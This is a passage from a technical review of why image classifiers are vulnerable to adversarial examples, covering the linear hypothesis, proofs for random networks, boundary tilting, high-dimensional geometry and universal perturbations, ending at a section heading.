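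"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two other possible causes. The first was that each network has its own weak points, in which case averaging several networks should remove most of them. But an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of images perturbed to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% of those perturbed to fool just one member. The second was that networks are vulnerable because they don't learn what real digits look like. A generative model trained to learn this still misclassified 97.5% of perturbed images.

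### Why perturbations transfer

The linear view also suggests why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. Under this view, a perturbation fools a second network if it is long enough and has a positive inner product with that network's loss gradient. Two networks trained for the same task should have similar gradients if both resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier hardly changes when it is trained on a different sample of images for the same task, which would explain why perturbations transfer between networks trained on different halves of MNIST.

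This account also predicts that different models will make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the shallow softmax and RBF models perturbed digits that a deep maxout network had misclassified. Softmax chose the same wrong class 54.6% of the time, and RBF 16.0%. Much of that gap came from the models' different error rates. Among digits that both models in a pair got wrong, softmax agreed with maxout 84.6% of the time, and RBF agreed with maxout 54.3% of the time.

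The linear view predicts the higher agreement with softmax. The 54.3% is harder to interpret. The RBF network agreed with softmax at a similar rate, 53.6%, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this to mean that even the RBF network is partly linear. But some digits look alike, so any two models might agree on many errors whether or not they are linear. The researchers concluded only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer.

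### Proofs for networks with random weights

A series of theorems starting in 2020 made part of the argument exact for networks with random weights, as they are before training. For a linear score, if the input is scaled so that $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$ and each weight is drawn from a bell curve with variance $1/d$, then $\|w\|_2$ is about 1. The score is typically about 1 in size, because a random $w$ is nearly perpendicular to $x$. A step of length about 1 along $w$ can change the score enough to flip its sign, and this step is only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as long as the input.

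Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that a random two-layer network behaves in nearly the same way. Their proof for smooth units combines three estimates, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The score $|f(x)|$ is at most a constant.
2. The gradient's length $\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ is at least a constant.
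3. Over a step of length $R$, the gradient changes by at most about $R/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms.

A step of constant length flips the sign if the slope stays nearly constant along it, which by the third estimate it does when $d$ is large. With ReLU units, the gradient changes only when units switch on or off. The input to each hidden unit is typically about 1 in size, and a step of length 1 in a direction fixed in advance changes it by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 150{,}528$, the chance that a given unit switches is at most 1.3%, by a bound in the proof. The harder part of the proof extends the argument to every direction at once, including that of the gradient.

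Bubeck and colleagues described their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis. They also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer and more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a single gradient step flipped the network's output on every sample. Deeper networks had to be larger for this to happen.

The earliest of these theorems did not need near-linearity. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that the gradient stays large enough throughout a small region around the input that an attacker who keeps following it as its direction changes must flip the sign of the network's output. This is a free-direction attack, so their result leaves open whether moving only in the starting direction would have been enough.

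*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper networks and concluded that these networks compute functions "very close to linear". *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) then removed the upper limit on width. It proved only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for a one-step attack to work.

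*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that small adversarial perturbations exist for convolutional networks. The proof uses the geometry of high-dimensional rotations instead of linearity, and it gives no way to find the perturbations. Daniely and Mehalel's 2026 theorem on single gradient steps provides a way to find them, and its proof again relies on the gradient changing little nearby.

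| Theorem | Random networks covered | Condition on layer widths | How to find the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | each layer much narrower than the last | follow the gradient |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, ReLU or smooth | less than exponential in $d$; for ReLU, also somewhat wider than $d$ | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | no extreme gaps between layers | one gradient step |
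| Montanari and Wu | fixed depth, nearly any unit | widths grow with $d$, at any rate | one gradient step |
| Daniely | convolutional, fixed depth for ReLU | no upper limit | no method given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth units, fixed depth | little growth from layer to layer | one gradient step |

Depth matters more than the table suggests. In Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, the constant multiplying $1/\sqrt{d}$ grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee is weak for a network with dozens of layers. They also proved that if depth grows fast enough with $d$, a random ReLU network can give almost the same output for every input, in which case there is no nearby decision boundary.

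None of these theorems covers a trained network. Training makes the weights depend on the data and usually increases the lead of the right class, but the proofs apply only when the score is small compared with $\|\nabla f\|_2 \|x\|_2$. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham ran a small check on networks with two to eight layers, trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits. They scaled each image to length 28 and found that gradient descent changed the predicted class of most images within a few units of distance. One unit is $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 3.6%, of the image's length, so the distances were of roughly the predicted order. This doesn't show that the networks were linear, because the attack took multiple steps and was tested on only one simple task.

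*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, in some settings, gradient training leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions with small adversarial perturbations, even though robust networks that classify the training data correctly exist. In those settings, the same perturbation works for every training example. But as Montanari and Wu point out, the result applies only to training sets of at most about $\sqrt{d}$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension. For 224 by 224 colour images, that is around 388 examples, while ImageNet has more than a million.

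### Tanay and Griffin's objection

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) objects to the first step of the original argument. The change $w \cdot \delta$ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary score $w \cdot x$ if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. An attack has to overcome that score, so its success depends on the ratio of $w \cdot \delta$ to $w \cdot x$, which need not change as the number of pixels grows.

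They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, with a little added noise, and training a linear support vector machine at each size. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required a perturbation with an l2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is a typical change of 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The digits were no easier to attack at the larger size, even though they had 51 times as many dimensions.

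A second experiment showed that a linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions need not be vulnerable. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained model gave almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. Moving an image from the black class towards the boundary turned its right half grey. Moving it further turned that half white, and the image then really did belong to the other class.

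Tanay and Griffin proposed that vulnerability depends on the position of the decision boundary relative to the data. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the images well and still lean towards them in a direction in which they hardly vary, which Tanay and Griffin called boundary tilting.

Suppose each image has two values, $u$ and $v$, where $u$ is $1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, and $v$ stays within about 0.01 of zero in both. A model with the score $u$ classifies every image correctly, and each image is a distance of about 1 from the decision boundary. A model with the score $u + 10v$ also classifies every image correctly, because $10v$ is never more than about 0.1. But its weight vector has length $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, so the image at $(1, 0)$ is only 0.0995 from the boundary. The shortest perturbation that reaches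 the boundary is nearly all in $v$, which changes by about 0.1, ten times its largest value in the data. Test images don't contain such changes, so test accuracy doesn't measure the model's vulnerability to them.

Tanay and Griffin measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the averages of the two classes. For MNIST 3s and 7s, they varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting every training example exactly. With the strongest penalty, the angle was about 4 degrees, and the perturbations were easy to see, resembling the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. With weak penalties, the angle rose to about 83 degrees, and the perturbations became faint and noisy, much like those that fool deep networks on ImageNet, although the classifier was still linear.

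They suggested that the faint perturbations come from overfitting and that better regularisation might remove them. One of their results is hard to reconcile with this. When they rescaled each pixel according to how much it varies and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the error fell to 1.2%, yet the tilt was about 86 degrees. Rescaling magnifies the pixels that hardly vary, which tends to make the model put weight on them. So a classifier can be strongly tilted without overfitting in the usual sense of losing accuracy on new images.

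### What the linear view can answer

A defender of the linear view has to give up the claim that linearity and many dimensions are enough by themselves. The black-and-white images refute it. But the objection about the ordinary score depends on how closely the images line up with the weights. For a score $w \cdot x$ with no constant term, the distance to the boundary as a share of the image's length is

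$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2 \|x\|_2} = |\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between image and weights. Enlarging a digit repeats the same information in more pixels, so the angle stays about the same and so does the relative distance. If the image and the weights are unrelated, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and shrinks as $d$ grows. Montanari and Wu state the linear argument in this form: for most inputs, the score is small compared with the product of the two lengths.

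The black-and-white images are an extreme case of good alignment. Measured from mid-grey, their cosine with the ideal weights is about 0.87, because each pixel in the right half is enough to identify the class. MNIST lies between these images and ImageNet. DeepFool's relative distances were several times $1/\sqrt{d}$ on MNIST but close to $1/\sqrt{d}$ on ImageNet, which is about as short as they would be if the weights were unrelated to the image. These distances are not exact cosines, because real networks have constant terms and curved boundaries, but they suggest why enlarging MNIST digits may be a poor guide to ImageNet.

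The linear argument does not explain why training would leave the alignment so poor. Tilting is one possible explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed (2023) studied training data confined to a subspace of the input space. Ordinary gradient training changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so any part of the initial random weights that is perpendicular to the data does not change. Melamed proved that the trained networks keep large gradients in those perpendicular directions, where small perturbations can fool them. In this setting, the vulnerability of random networks therefore remains after training, and the resulting boundary is much like a tilted one. Smaller initial weights or an l2 penalty on the weights reduce the problem.

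The two accounts are compatible, since Tanay and Griffin worked out their mathematics for linear classifiers. They differ mainly in the remedy. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped for better optimisers that could train more nonlinear models, while Tanay and Griffin wanted to stop the boundary from tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training already does this.

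Iterative attacks are a more direct problem for the linear view. Salvatore and colleagues say that PGD's advantage over FGSM is hard to explain on this view, since recomputing the gradient would gain nothing on a truly linear model. One possible reply is that a network need only be linear enough for the first direction to work on most images, and that later steps exploit the remaining curvature. This reply is weakest for adversarially trained networks. Bubeck and colleagues note that training against one-step attacks can produce networks that largely resist a single step but still fail under several, so something other than near-linearity must explain the remaining errors in those networks.

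## Explanations from high input dimension

The linear argument depends on the number of input values because it adds up many tiny changes. Three other arguments also start from high dimension, and people often confuse them. The first is that the usual random initial weights give a network a larger total slope on larger images. The second, which is purely geometric, is that in a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that isn't extremely small. The third is that training images vary in only a small share of the available directions, and training hardly corrects the network's slopes in the rest.

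### Gradients that grow with image size

In the linear argument, the effect of an l-infinity perturbation grows in proportion to $d$, the number of input values, as long as the weights keep their size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that they don't. Designers give a unit with $d$ inputs random initial weights with a variance of about $1/d$, so that its output has the same typical size however many inputs it has. The typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the perturbation changes the output by about

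$$\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

They proved that deep ReLU networks show the same growth before training, almost regardless of architecture. The proof counts paths through the network:

1. The slope of a logit with respect to one input value is a sum over all the paths from that input to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU unit on it is off.
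2. Square this sum and average over the random weights. The products of two different paths average to zero, so only the squares remain.
3. A weight into a unit with $k$ inputs has variance $2/k$, and the unit is on half the time. Each unit on a path therefore contributes a factor of $1/k$.
4. Now imagine a random walk that starts at the logit and keeps stepping back to a randomly chosen input of the current unit. The product of the factors $1/k$ is the probability that the walk takes that path. The walk always ends at some input value, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1.
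5. If the network treats all $d$ input values alike, each gets a share of $1/d$, and the typical slope is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

The l2 norm of a logit's gradient is therefore about 1 at any image size. Its l1 norm, which determines the damage from an l-infinity attack, grows as $\sqrt{d}$. Neither norm depends on the network's depth or layer widths. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual networks such as ResNet-50, whose shortcut connections don't have random initial weights.

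To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size, but the l1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with it. PGD training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point.

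Copied pixels add no information. A network could average the copies and be as robust per pixel as it was on the small images, but ordinary training didn't find that solution. The researchers therefore attributed the vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images. This also helps explain why Tanay and Griffin saw no such effect when they enlarged MNIST digits. Their support vector machine penalised large weights, and that penalty is smallest when the weight is spread evenly over identical pixels.

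Extra pixels can help a defender when they carry information. On a 12-class set of ImageNet photographs, PGD training gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness with 256×256 images than with downscaled copies.

The attacks in the resizing tests used a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one step on the 256-level scale. A separate test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images used a budget of 0.5%, and the average gradient norm still predicted a network's vulnerability almost exactly, regardless of the training method. A linear approximation is more accurate for such small perturbations, so these results don't show whether the same relationship holds at 8/255.

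If large initial gradients make networks vulnerable, average pooling should help, because it replaces a group of $k$ values by their mean and so has fixed weights of $1/k$ instead of random ones near $1/\sqrt{k}$. In theory, a network that shrinks its images entirely by average pooling should have gradients that don't depend on $d$. Trained networks with average pooling were more robust than the others but fell well short of this prediction, because training made their gradients about ten times larger than at the start.

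### Concentration of measure

The geometric argument does not involve weights. It is easiest to see on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The squares of a point's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate of a random point is typically only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. When $n$ is large, almost all the surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

Suppose a classifier labels every point on a sphere correctly except those in a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface is small and far from most points. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share reaches almost to the equator.

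| Dimensions | Distance from the equator to a cap with 1% of the surface | To a cap with one millionth of the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

A cap is the best case for the defender. Of all error regions with a given share of the surface, it has the greatest average distance from the other points. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this fact to show that if a classifier misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

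$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. The numerator grows very slowly as errors become rarer. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance.

They tested this on the artificial task of deciding whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a version of PGD that projects each step back onto the sphere, so that every point it tries is a legitimate input with the same true label. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. Across 60 networks with three architectures, the measured distances were close to the largest possible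 given the networks' error rates. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

The bound does not limit a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it learned a boundary with no errors. With a million examples, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. They also trained the network starting from a perfect boundary. Within 1,000 steps, the average loss had fallen and adversarial examples had appeared, because greater confidence on typical points lowered the loss by more than the very rare errors raised it.

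Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for any initial errors. Take a class whose region covers at most half the sphere. Everything outside that region then covers at least half, so nearly every point of the sphere is within a short distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Only a small safe area remains, and the class can avoid trouble only by packing its images into that area. If the class is nowhere more than $V$ times as dense as an even spread, a random image from it is either misclassified already or within $\varepsilon$ of a different label with probability at least

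$$1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For $n = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the expression is 99.997% if the class is evenly spread ($V = 1$) and 97.1% if $V = 1{,}000$. If $V = 40{,}000$, it is below zero, so it gives no guarantee.

Images lie in a cube, since each value is between 0 and 1, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result there. After a later correction to the exponent, the probability for l2 perturbations is at least

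$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the greatest density of the class. With an even spread and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 99.3%, whatever the number of dimensions. A length of 1 is tiny in a cube of 150,528 dimensions, whose diagonal is 388. The l-infinity version of the bound is much weaker and guarantees nothing at a budget like 4/255.

These proofs show that nearby errors exist but don't provide a way to find them. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats whether errors exist and how to find them as separate questions, because a model may have many vulnerable points that a given attack can't reach.

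### How spread out real images are

The theorem's implications depend on $U$. Adversarial examples are unavoidable if images fill their cube fairly evenly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them if each class occupies a small enough part of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues showed that dimension alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a classifier is. They replaced every MNIST pixel with a $b$ by $b$ block of identical pixels and proved that the best possible classifier then tolerates perturbations exactly $b$ times as long. The images also become $b$ times as long, so the tolerated perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way were much easier to fool on larger digits, but with adversarial training the tolerated length doubled each time the image width doubled, as it would for the best possible classifier.

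Shafahi and colleagues then compared two datasets with almost the same number of input values, MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 (3,136 values) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class more widely and so lowers $U$.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a version of their bound on MNIST and found that the geometry allowed errors to be much farther from the digits than a real network's errors were. They constructed an error region by cutting off the extreme end of the direction in which digits vary most. This region contained 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to it was 6.59. A real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, about a fifth of that distance.

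Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, measured how tightly natural images are packed. For each class in three image collections, they fitted a box around the images, with sides along the directions in which the class varies most and least. They wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, so a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller box. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. It also rose with resolution in the other two collections, from 0.82 to 2.27 and from 1.28 to 2.70.

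The density of a class in such a box is at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if the mean squared change per value is above roughly $\lambda/\pi$. Even at $\lambda = 0.80$, that is 0.25, or a typical change of half the full range in every value. The attacks in the same paper needed mean squared changes of about $10^{-4}$ or less. The evidence that $\lambda$ grows with resolution is weaker than the evidence that it is large. The researchers had to generate extra images by flipping, cropping and filtering the originals, and at 96 by 96 they had only about 30,000 images per class for 27,648 dimensions. They therefore probably underestimated the narrowest sides of the box, which would inflate $\lambda$. But the theorem already fails to apply at 32 by 32, where they had about ten images per dimension.

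Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that packing of this kind is necessary for robustness, but a guarantee also requires the classes to be well separated, and nobody has a practical way to check that for real images. So neither the concentration theorems nor the measurements settle whether image classifiers must be vulnerable.

Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* applies the same kind of inequality to rotations, so it needs no assumption about how images are distributed, but its result covers only networks with random weights.

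### Directions the training data never visit

If images occupy so little of the cube, most directions lead away from them. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gives a rough estimate of how many directions account for most of the variation. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi report that 95% of the variation lies in 216 of 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 images and in 153 of 784 for MNIST.

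Their theorems concern the extreme case in which the data have no variation at all in $\ell$ of the $d$ directions, so that a two-layer ReLU network keeps its random initial weights there. At any point among the data, the part of the gradient that points away from the data has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

with high probability, where $m$ is the number of hidden units and $k$ the number that are on. If half the units are on and nearly all directions are unvisited, this is about 0.5. Meanwhile, training almost stops once the network's scores are moderately large, so images near the decision boundary have scores that grow only very slowly with $d$. A typical image has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$ in this scaling. A step much shorter than the image should therefore be enough to change its class.

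A steep gradient at one point doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will cross the decision boundary, because the slope could flatten out on the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that does cross it. The perturbation adds up the parts of all the hidden units' initial weights that are orthogonal to the data subspace, with signs chosen to favour the wrong class. Because it includes every unit, whereas the gradient includes only those active for a given image, its direction is the same for all images, up to sign, and only the necessary length differs. However, the proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units, $d$ is the number of input values, and $\ell$ is the number of dimensions orthogonal to the data subspace. With 3,072 input values and data in 216 dimensions, that allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues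 consider this a limit of their proof technique. The theorem about the gradient has no such restriction.

In the theory, reducing the variance of the initial weights from $1/d$ to $1/d^2$ makes the slopes away from the data so small that an adversarial perturbation would have to be about as long as the image. An l2 penalty gradually has a similar effect, because each training step multiplies the unvisited part of the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty.

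Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy, smaller initial weights, using a three-layer network and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. The smaller weights moved the decision boundary further from the data in directions outside those 32 dimensions and also protected against unrestricted PGD, but they had almost no effect on attacks that stayed within the 32 dimensions.

Neither remedy is likely to be enough for large networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that shrinking the initial weights of a deep network makes its signal die out before it reaches the output, so training fails. Weight penalties are already common, and networks trained with them remain easy to fool, even though 100,000 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$ would reduce the unvisited weights to 0.7% of their initial size. One reason may be that real images vary a little in every direction, so training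 does change these weights, sometimes for the worse.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) model natural images as a thin sheet, or manifold, in a much larger space. They suggest that training moves the decision boundary from a random starting position in two phases. In the first, which is fast, training pulls the boundary close to the sheet almost everywhere. In the second, which is slower, it pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that the boundary passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Shallow dimples require less bending than deep ones, and they are enough if the network's scores change steeply off the sheet. An attacker can then cross the boundary by moving an image a short way off the sheet.

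They watched both phases happen in two-layer networks trained on points along a line in a plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. The picture also accounts for several known facts:

- Perturbations are short because the boundary is close to the sheet.
- Perturbations look like noise because a direction that leaves the sheet has little to do with what any real image looks like. (The fragile-features explanation, by contrast, holds that these directions carry information about the class.)
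- Adversarial training costs accuracy because it deepens the dimples, and a boundary with deep dimples has to bend sharply between neighbouring images of different classes.
- Perturbations of adversarially trained networks partly resemble the target class because, once the dimples are deep, the shortest way across the boundary runs partly along the sheet.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found some indirect support for this kind of account in their CIFAR-10 networks. During training, the loss gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap widened in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. They suggested that away from the training points, a network tends to return to the slopes it had before training. But test images are ordinary photographs, so this evidence concerns the gaps between training images as much as directions in which no images lie.

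Directions that lead away from the data can't fully explain adversarial vulnerability, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because attackers also find adversarial examples that stay among the data. For example, every error on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres was a point that the data distribution could have produced.

### Feature compression

A network can also ignore directions in which the data do vary. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with the best possible classifier on a simple task. The data are $d$ random points in $d$ dimensions, each with its own label and with coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. Any two points are at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest labelled point tolerates every perturbation shorter than about $\sqrt{d/2}$.

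Now suppose a linear network's logit for each label is 1 at that label's point and 0 at all the others. The logit cannot vary along the $d-1$ directions that the other points span, so it depends on only the one remaining direction. The labelled point has length about $\sqrt{d}$, but its component in that direction is only about 1. An attacker can erase this component and raise another label's logit to 1 with a perturbation of length about 2, however large $d$ is. With 3,072 dimensions, the nearest-point classifier would withstand perturbations up to length 39. The network's robustness is thus of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible.

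Both classifiers withstand random noise about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation that fools them. Gao and colleagues argue that this gap can't by itself explain why networks are fragile, because the best classifier has it too. They attribute the fragility more to the gradient's direction than to its size, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues focused on size.

The result extends to some nonlinear networks and to exponentially many points, but it still covers only random points, for which the nearest labelled point always has the correct label. Photographs of the same object can differ greatly pixel by pixel, so nobody knows how robust the best classifier for photographs would be, or how much less robust real networks are.

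### The same images at several resolutions

Most comparisons across input dimensions either use images of different subjects or artificially enlarge small images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Their three datasets were VegSeed (4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (17,411 images from ten AI generators, where the task is to identify the generator).

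They tested 192 networks across four architectures, each with ordinary training, adversarial training, or JPEG compression or denoising of the input. They attacked each network with an l2 version of PGD that had an effectively unlimited budget and stopped as soon as the class changed. For each network they recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

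For the most robust network at each resolution, this fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB between 64 and 400 pixels. Converting the figures shows what happened to the individual values and to the total length:

| Collection | Typical change per value, in 255ths: 64 pixels | 400 pixels | l2 length: 64 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
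| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger images needed smaller changes per pixel but a larger total perturbation in l2 norm, so whether they were easier to attack depends on the measure. They had 39 times as many values, so the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if the l2 distance to the boundary had stayed constant, as it would with a constant lead and the constant l2 gradient norm of an untrained network. It would not have fallen at all if the networks had been equally robust per pixel. The actual decrease was between these two.

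Some of the fall comes from comparing different networks, because the most robust network on VegSeed was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the fall was a factor of 5.6.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also estimated how much longer a perturbation must be to force one particular wrong class instead of any wrong class. They proved that if every class's region occupies at least a fixed share $V_0$ of the cube, the extra l2 length needed is about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$, which doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. For a share of one in a thousand, it is about 1.5. This extra length is negligible only if the untargeted perturbation is much longer, and in these experiments the untargeted perturbation was between about 1 and 5. The theorem also assumes that classes are spread out, but the same researchers had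 found that real images are not.

In the experiments, targeted attacks on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9. For the hardest target class at 400 pixels, the ratios ranged from 3.2 to 6.5. Targeted attacks were possible for every pair of original and target classes.

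The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the networks themselves. Their fourth architecture shows how hard these are to separate. It resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to CLIP, an image encoder whose weights they kept frozen. The encoder therefore had the same weights and number of inputs at every image size, yet without any defence the mean squared change needed for an attack on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the images got larger. Larger initial gradients can't explain this drop. A more likely reason is that enlarging a 64-pixel image blurs any perturbation in it, while perturbations to a larger image can also carry fine detail to the encoder.

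## Universal perturbations and curved decision boundaries

A linear model has the same weak direction at every image. Deep networks are not linear, and a perturbation that FGSM or DeepFool computes for one image fails on most others. Yet Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single vector, called a universal perturbation, can change a network's prediction on most photographs. The decision boundaries around different images must therefore have something in common.

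### Building one perturbation for many images

The algorithm starts with a set of images and a perturbation $v$ of zero.

1. Take an image $x_i$ and check whether adding $v$ already changes its predicted class. If it does, go on to the next image.
2. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to estimate the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that changes the class of $x_i + v$.
3. Add the push to $v$ and project the result back into the budget.
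4. Keep going through the set, several times if necessary, until $v$ changes the class of a chosen share of the images.

The resulting universal perturbation fits the budget, but the algorithm doesn't look for the shortest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scored the perturbation by its fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. The fooling rate differs slightly from the attack success rate because it also counts images that the network had already misclassified.

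They computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on 50,000 others. With pixel values from 0 to 255, they limited the perturbation's size to 2,000 in l2 norm or 10 in l-infinity norm, each about 4% of the norm of an average image. The last column of the table gives the range of fooling rates on the other five networks when they added one network's l-infinity perturbation to the images.

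| Network | l2 | l-infinity | l-infinity, on the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

The perturbations had almost the same fooling rates on the images used to compute them, so they had not simply adapted to those images. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, one for every two classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs.

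A network has many universal perturbations. When the researchers shuffled the images and ran the algorithm again on GoogLeNet, they got vectors that were nearly perpendicular to one another. This variety makes the perturbations hard to remove by training. The researchers gave VGG-F five more passes through the training data, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half the images. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round the figure was 80.0%, and more rounds didn't help.

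### Boundaries that face similar ways

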